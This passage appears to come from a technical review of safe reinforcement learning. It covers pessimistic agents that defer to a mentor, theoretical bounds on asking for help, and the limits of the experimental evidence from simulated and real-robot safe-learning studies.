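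Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's initial beliefs give some probability to the true world and to the mentor's true policy, and that the real rewards never fall below some positive number. They let each possible world depend on the entire history, so they don't assume that the agent can recover from mistakes or that the world stays the same.

Under these assumptions, the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and one earns twice as much reward as the other, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

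The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, for example an explosion. The argument uses a copy of the true world in which all rewards permanently become zero after E. The two worlds are identical until E happens, so no evidence before then can make the copy less probable relative to the true world. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the copy in step 1. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

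The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true world and c is the probability of the copy relative to it. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, a failure probability of 1 per cent requires β = 0.99999. The designers don't have to describe E, but the agent's set of possible worlds must be rich enough to include the copy.

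The result protects against a disaster only if the mentor doesn't cause it. It also applies to harmless novelties, so a very pessimistic agent leaves many useful discoveries to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the exact agent is practical only for very simple sets of worlds. Their performance results don't specify how long learning takes.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent that asks for help too rarely can be almost certain to fail, even with a perfect mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves this by dividing the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and the mentor's advice in one section reveals nothing about the others.

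Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 90 per cent of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. In this construction, the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong action can be only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

The result is much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent also needs *local generalization*, the assumption that the mentor's advice for one state is nearly as good in similar states. If s and s′ are two states and μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in s, then

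|μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the agent can then become almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended this to decision problems in which actions have lasting effects and the agent must also earn reward. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes each action. If the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar state, the agent takes it, and otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its proposals. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about all of them.

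Over T steps with n state coordinates, both the number of questions and the reward lost compared with the mentor grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The share of steps on which the agent asks a question therefore shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). If we ignore constants, reducing this share to 1 per cent takes 100 million steps for one coordinate and 10²⁰ for four. At 60 decisions a second, 10²⁰ steps would take about 50 billion years. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs exact distances between states. They expect that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce questions.

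Some experimental evidence also supports asking for help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents in simulated control tasks to recognise and avoid irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. The agents asked for help if they entered such a state anyway, and they needed less human intervention than agents trained with existing methods. Because the help comes after the mistake, this approach works only if a human can repair the mistake.

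A mentor can replace the safe initial policy in the second premise. In Cohen and Hutter's theory, a mentor can also replace much of the list of harms in the fourth premise. The first premise remains in another form, either as the assumption that a set of worlds includes the true one or as an assumption of local generalization. The third premise can become harder to satisfy, because a human can't advise a race car 60 times a second.

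### How far the evidence reaches

| What describes the state | Tasks | Learning on real hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A square on a grid | Exploring maps of Mars | No |
| 2 coordinates | Pendulum | No |
| 4 coordinates | Cart-pole, simulated racing car | No |
| 11 coordinates | Hopping robot | No |
| Camera images | Safety Gym, cart-pole | No |
| Motion-capture measurements | Small race car | Yes |

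The hopping robot is weak evidence, because its backup policy acted at every step. In the image-based cart-pole task, Wendl and colleagues gave SOOPER three consecutive 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images. A pretrained network compressed them into a shorter list of numbers, and SOOPER learned how those numbers change. It stayed within its budget, but designers would have little basis for choosing a norm bound for such numbers.

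Guarantees also become harder to obtain as the number of coordinates grows. Vignola and colleagues draw a finite number of dynamics models at random and require the policy to be safe in all of them. Their proof requires enough models for at least one to be close to the true dynamics. With a norm bound of 2 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives a minimum of 8,900 models for 4 coordinates and more than 10 billion for 11. The actual requirement is higher because these figures omit a term that depends on how close that model must be. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

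Vignola and colleagues also report safe learning on a real robot. Wendl and colleagues' learning curves for the race car show only the average cost over the five runs. Even if all five runs stayed within the limit, the chance that a new run would exceed it could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.
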